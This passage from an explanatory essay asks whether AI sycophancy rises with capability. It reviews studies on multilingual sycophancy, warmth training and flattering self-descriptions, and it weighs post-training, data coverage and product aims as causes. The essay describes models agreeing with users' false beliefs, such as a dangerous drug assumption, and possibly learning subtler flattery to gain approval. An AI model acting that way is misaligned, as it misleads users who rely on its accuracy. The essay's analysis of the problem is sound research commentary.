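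In Petrova and Burden's tests, more capable models tended to behave better on the 37 behaviours taken together. Sycophancy on its own could follow a different pattern.

Findeis and colleagues' method of counting compliments, with GPT-4o as a fixed point of comparison, could track more visible kinds of flattery. But it would miss a model that stops saying "great question" and still tells people they were right to shout at their sister.

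### Is capability the cause?

Even if newer models were more sycophantic or less pleasant, greater capability might not be the cause. Developers usually change several things at once, including a model's post-training, intended uses and default tone.

Post-training alone can have a large effect on these qualities, as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o showed. The models that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained for warmth also became more sycophantic, although most kept their mathematical ability and general knowledge.

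A lack of suitable training data may matter too. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six fairly small models in 38 languages. They gave each model a statement with a sycophantic reply and a non-sycophantic one, then calculated which reply the model was more likely to produce, without using ratings from users or AI judges. In languages that developers rarely include in post-training, such as Khmer and Lao, every model favoured the sycophantic reply 11 to 36 percentage points more often than in widely used languages.

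The increase was largest for Sarvam-M, the largest model at 24 billion parameters. Sarvam-M was built with Indian languages in mind, and it was no more sycophantic in less common languages such as Hindi and Tamil than in widely used ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that the coverage of the training data matters, not model size. Six models from different developers are too few to rule out an effect of size, but the pattern shows how a model could improve for most of its users while remaining sycophantic in Khmer.

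The same could be true of cultural fit more generally. If a new model is better in English and unchanged in Khmer, Khmer speakers are no worse off, but the gap between them and English speakers has grown. PRISM and Community Alignment, the main international collections of preferences, can't show whether cultural fit is getting better or worse, because neither collected preferences again a few years later, using the same requests and newer models.

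Product aims are another possible cause. A company that wants a model to write code or run long tasks may make it terse, and people who talk to it about holidays may then find it cold. Terra's results would fit this explanation but don't confirm it. Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick had the opposite style, with long, enthusiastic answers. In both cases, ratings of the model's manner would be weak evidence about the effects of capability.

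The growing share of "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena suggests that users' expectations also change. An assistant's personality could therefore seem worse every year even if it stayed the same. Someone who found a chatbot's cheerfulness charming in 2023 may be tired of it by now, and may compare the chatbot with an assistant that remembers their previous conversations.

Capability could still play a part. A model that is better at working out what people mean is probably also better at working out what they want to hear. In Eichstaedt and Salecha's experiments, newer and larger models described themselves more flatteringly in personality tests, which is consistent with this, although describing oneself favourably isn't the same as flattering a user. But a model that knows more medicine is also better able to notice that the woman on warfarin is wrong about ibuprofen, and can explain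 the danger more convincingly.

Which of these effects is stronger probably depends on what the developer rewards in training. If it's users' approval, a more capable model may learn subtler ways to get it, such as dropping the obvious compliments and finding plausible reasons to agree. The same ability could help a model learn to tell people they're wrong without driving them away, if training rewards accurate answers even when users dislike them.
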